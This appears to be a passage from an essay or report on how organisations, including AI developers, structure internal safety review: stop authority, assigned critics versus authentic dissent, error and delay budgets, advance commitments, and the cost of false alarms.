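Kroll and colleagues argue that a company can hold itself to a commitment when doing so serves its long-term business interests, such as preventing data loss. When safety conflicts with the company's interests in both the short and the long term, they think outsiders have to enforce the commitment. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had reached a similar conclusion while working at a payday lender. He objected to the business itself, so raising his concern internally would have meant asking the founders to close the company. He thought people with such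 concerns should go to legislators or the courts.

Some pressures on staff are also beyond an employer's control. An engineer in the United States on a work visa who is dismissed may have to find another job quickly or leave the country. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that a government body should oversee any use of AI that could injure or kill people.

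Regulation can help staff even before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cited existing or expected regulation to persuade leaders to invest in their work. This approach suits companies with established legal departments whose warnings leaders already take seriously.

But regulation does not ensure that the work is done well. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure may overstate the problem, since it would include auditors with only one unimplemented recommendation.

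Regulators also depend on insiders for information about emergent risks. They can require a company to investigate unexpected behaviour and protect the person who reports it, but somebody who works with the system usually has to notice the behaviour first.

### Assigned critics and authentic dissent

Separate risk staff are paid to find fault, which can make their objections easier to dismiss. Research on devil's advocates by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), which Kroll and colleagues cite, suggests that assigned critics have limited effect unless they believe the objection.

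One possible reason is that an objection carries little information if the critic would have objected anyway. Suppose one release in 20 has a serious fault. If a reviewer objects to every faulty release but also to nine in ten of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a serious fault only from 5% to about 5.5%. If an engineer objects to only half the faulty releases but to just one in 20 of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance to about 34%.

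This argument applies more to ritual criticism than to separate teams. A reviewer who has studied the evidence and believes a product is dangerous is an authentic dissenter, even if reviewing products is their job. Volunteers in a group experiment also have much less at stake than employees whose objection could delay a product.

An assigned role also has some advantages. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the National Academies workshop that people keep quiet about safety partly because they fear seeming incompetent or negative. Someone whose job is to object has an excuse to raise concerns. A "premortem" gives the whole team that excuse by asking members to imagine that the project has already failed and list possible reasons.

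Kroll and colleagues also recommend making criticism more specific. In an assurance case, an organisation states limited claims about a system's safety and the evidence for each. Critics can then test something specific, such as the assumption that users will notice a wrong answer. The organisation can also name who will challenge the claims and who will settle disagreements. Kroll and colleagues cite a study in which a sociologist was an especially valuable critic.

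### Error budgets as a hybrid

Site reliability engineering combines independent checks with responsibility inside product teams. It uses error budgets, which set how long a service may fail over a given period. If a company wants a service to work 99.9% of the time, its error budget is about 43 minutes in 30 days. A target of 99.99% would allow only about four minutes.

Suppose a faulty update takes the service down for 25 minutes in the first week. The developers then have about 18 minutes of their downtime budget left. If another outage lasts 20 minutes, they exceed the budget, and new releases stop until the service is back within its limit.

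Reliability engineers track failures and enforce the limit, while developers decide how to use the allowance. Developers can risk an ambitious update early in the month, but they may have to postpone later ones. This gives them a reason to find their own mistakes.

A clear limit also gives engineers a specific target, which responsible-AI staff often cannot provide. One participant told Ali and colleagues that engineers responded to fairness tests by asking whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. There was often no accepted answer.

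The standard textbook on the subject claims that an error budget "removes the politics" from negotiations between reliability engineers and developers. Kroll and colleagues argue that the politics instead moves earlier, to when leaders choose the target and agree to respect it. Leaders accept the restriction because customers leave unreliable services, but they have less commercial reason to accept one that protects people who are not customers.

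### Setting a budget for an unmeasured risk

An error budget works well for outages because they are easy to count, fairly common and usually reversible. A risk that nobody has measured may have none of these features. If the first failure is a disaster, stopping releases afterwards is too late. An organisation therefore cannot set a meaningful budget for the harm itself, but it could limit how much uncertainty it accepts.

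For example, it could allow each product no more than five unexplained test results and hold the next release if there were more. Staff would not have to prove that any of the results was dangerous. But a harmless oddity would count as much as an alarming one, and product teams would have a reason to record fewer unexplained results. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for avoiding accidents can similarly encourage them not to report any.

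Leaders could also give risk staff a delay budget of ten days each quarter, to use on any concern without first having to show that it is serious. The delays would take up at most about 11% of the quarter, and staff would have a reason to save the days for concerns they believed in. The budget would allow time for an investigation, which is often what someone with an odd observation needs most.

The idea is untested. Risk staff might use all ten days before the worst problem appeared, or need a month to investigate it. Leaders could also wait for the days to run out and then release the product unchanged. They should at least have to explain why in writing.

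### Whether leaders must agree in advance

Kroll and colleagues argue for agreeing beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. In their example, a junior pilot may be allowed to overrule a senior one, but this helps only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. The Challenger disaster fits this argument well, because managers were free to ignore the objections that engineers were allowed to raise.

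But dissent can work without a prior agreement. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to do the work and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. NASA also brought Starliner home without its crew after weeks of argument. But the engineer was willing to lose his job, and NASA had another spacecraft. Staff without such advantages need an agreement more.

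Agreeing in advance also does not guarantee that leaders will act. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its stress test when the result was bad. Anthropic later rewrote a policy that could require it to pause. An advance agreement is therefore most reliable when it is hard to change or when someone outside the company can enforce it.

For an emergent risk, the agreement can cover only who may call a halt and on what terms. For example, a company might require a release to wait a week if two senior engineers from different teams independently object.

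The argument for a separate safety team is strongest late in development. When practitioners in *Making the Right Thing* rejected product ideas on ethical grounds, they could do so through discussion alone because little money or reputation was at stake. Shortly before a launch, the same objection would threaten months of work.

Rakova and colleagues organised a workshop where participants worked in 13 groups of four to six people. Several groups recommended veto powers at many levels, from committees to board members, with whistleblower protection for individual employees. They thought other considerations should never overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and people responsible for meeting a launch date might have worried more about mistaken vetoes.

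### False alarms, delay and staff whom colleagues avoid

Even skilled risk staff will stop many safe releases if serious faults are rare. Suppose a company makes 200 releases a year and four have a serious fault. Risk staff stop three of those four, and wrongly stop 5% of the other 196, or about ten. Of their roughly 13 halts, fewer than a quarter are justified. If each halt lasts a week, the company accepts about four weeks of delay for every serious fault it catches.

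That may be worthwhile, especially if a fault could kill someone. But most product managers whose releases were stopped will have experienced a false alarm. They may start to describe major changes as minor or ask for a review only when the rules require one. If they keep a third of all releases away from the risk staff, the staff will catch two serious faults instead of three.

Taking away stop authority would not necessarily solve this. Suppose product teams showed every release to risk staff who could only advise, but leaders ignored half of their correct warnings. The company would then prevent only one or two of the four faults in a typical year. In this example, stop authority prevents more harm as long as the share of faulty releases that teams hide is smaller than the share of correct warnings that leaders would ignore. But teams are likely to hide the releases they expect risk staff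 to dislike, so avoidance could do more harm than the example suggests.

A company can make safety review harder to avoid by requiring it for certain kinds of change, such as giving a model access to payments, instead of letting each team decide whether to ask. It can also limit the delay from false alarms by setting a short time limit on each halt and allowing a quick appeal, whereas an absolute veto neither makes review harder to avoid nor limits these delays.

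Stop authority can also burden the person who holds it. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had started his company's AI ethics work and later left, partly because he expected to be the one who had to raise the alarm if a serious problem appeared near a launch. He felt unprotected, and said that people in such jobs were often not senior enough to make these decisions. Sharing the authority among several people and requiring a senior executive to answer them quickly would reduce that pressure.

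Some ethics staff avoid conflict by changing how they present their work. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably gets her into more meetings, but it is much less useful against harms that customers enjoy than against harms that make the product worse.
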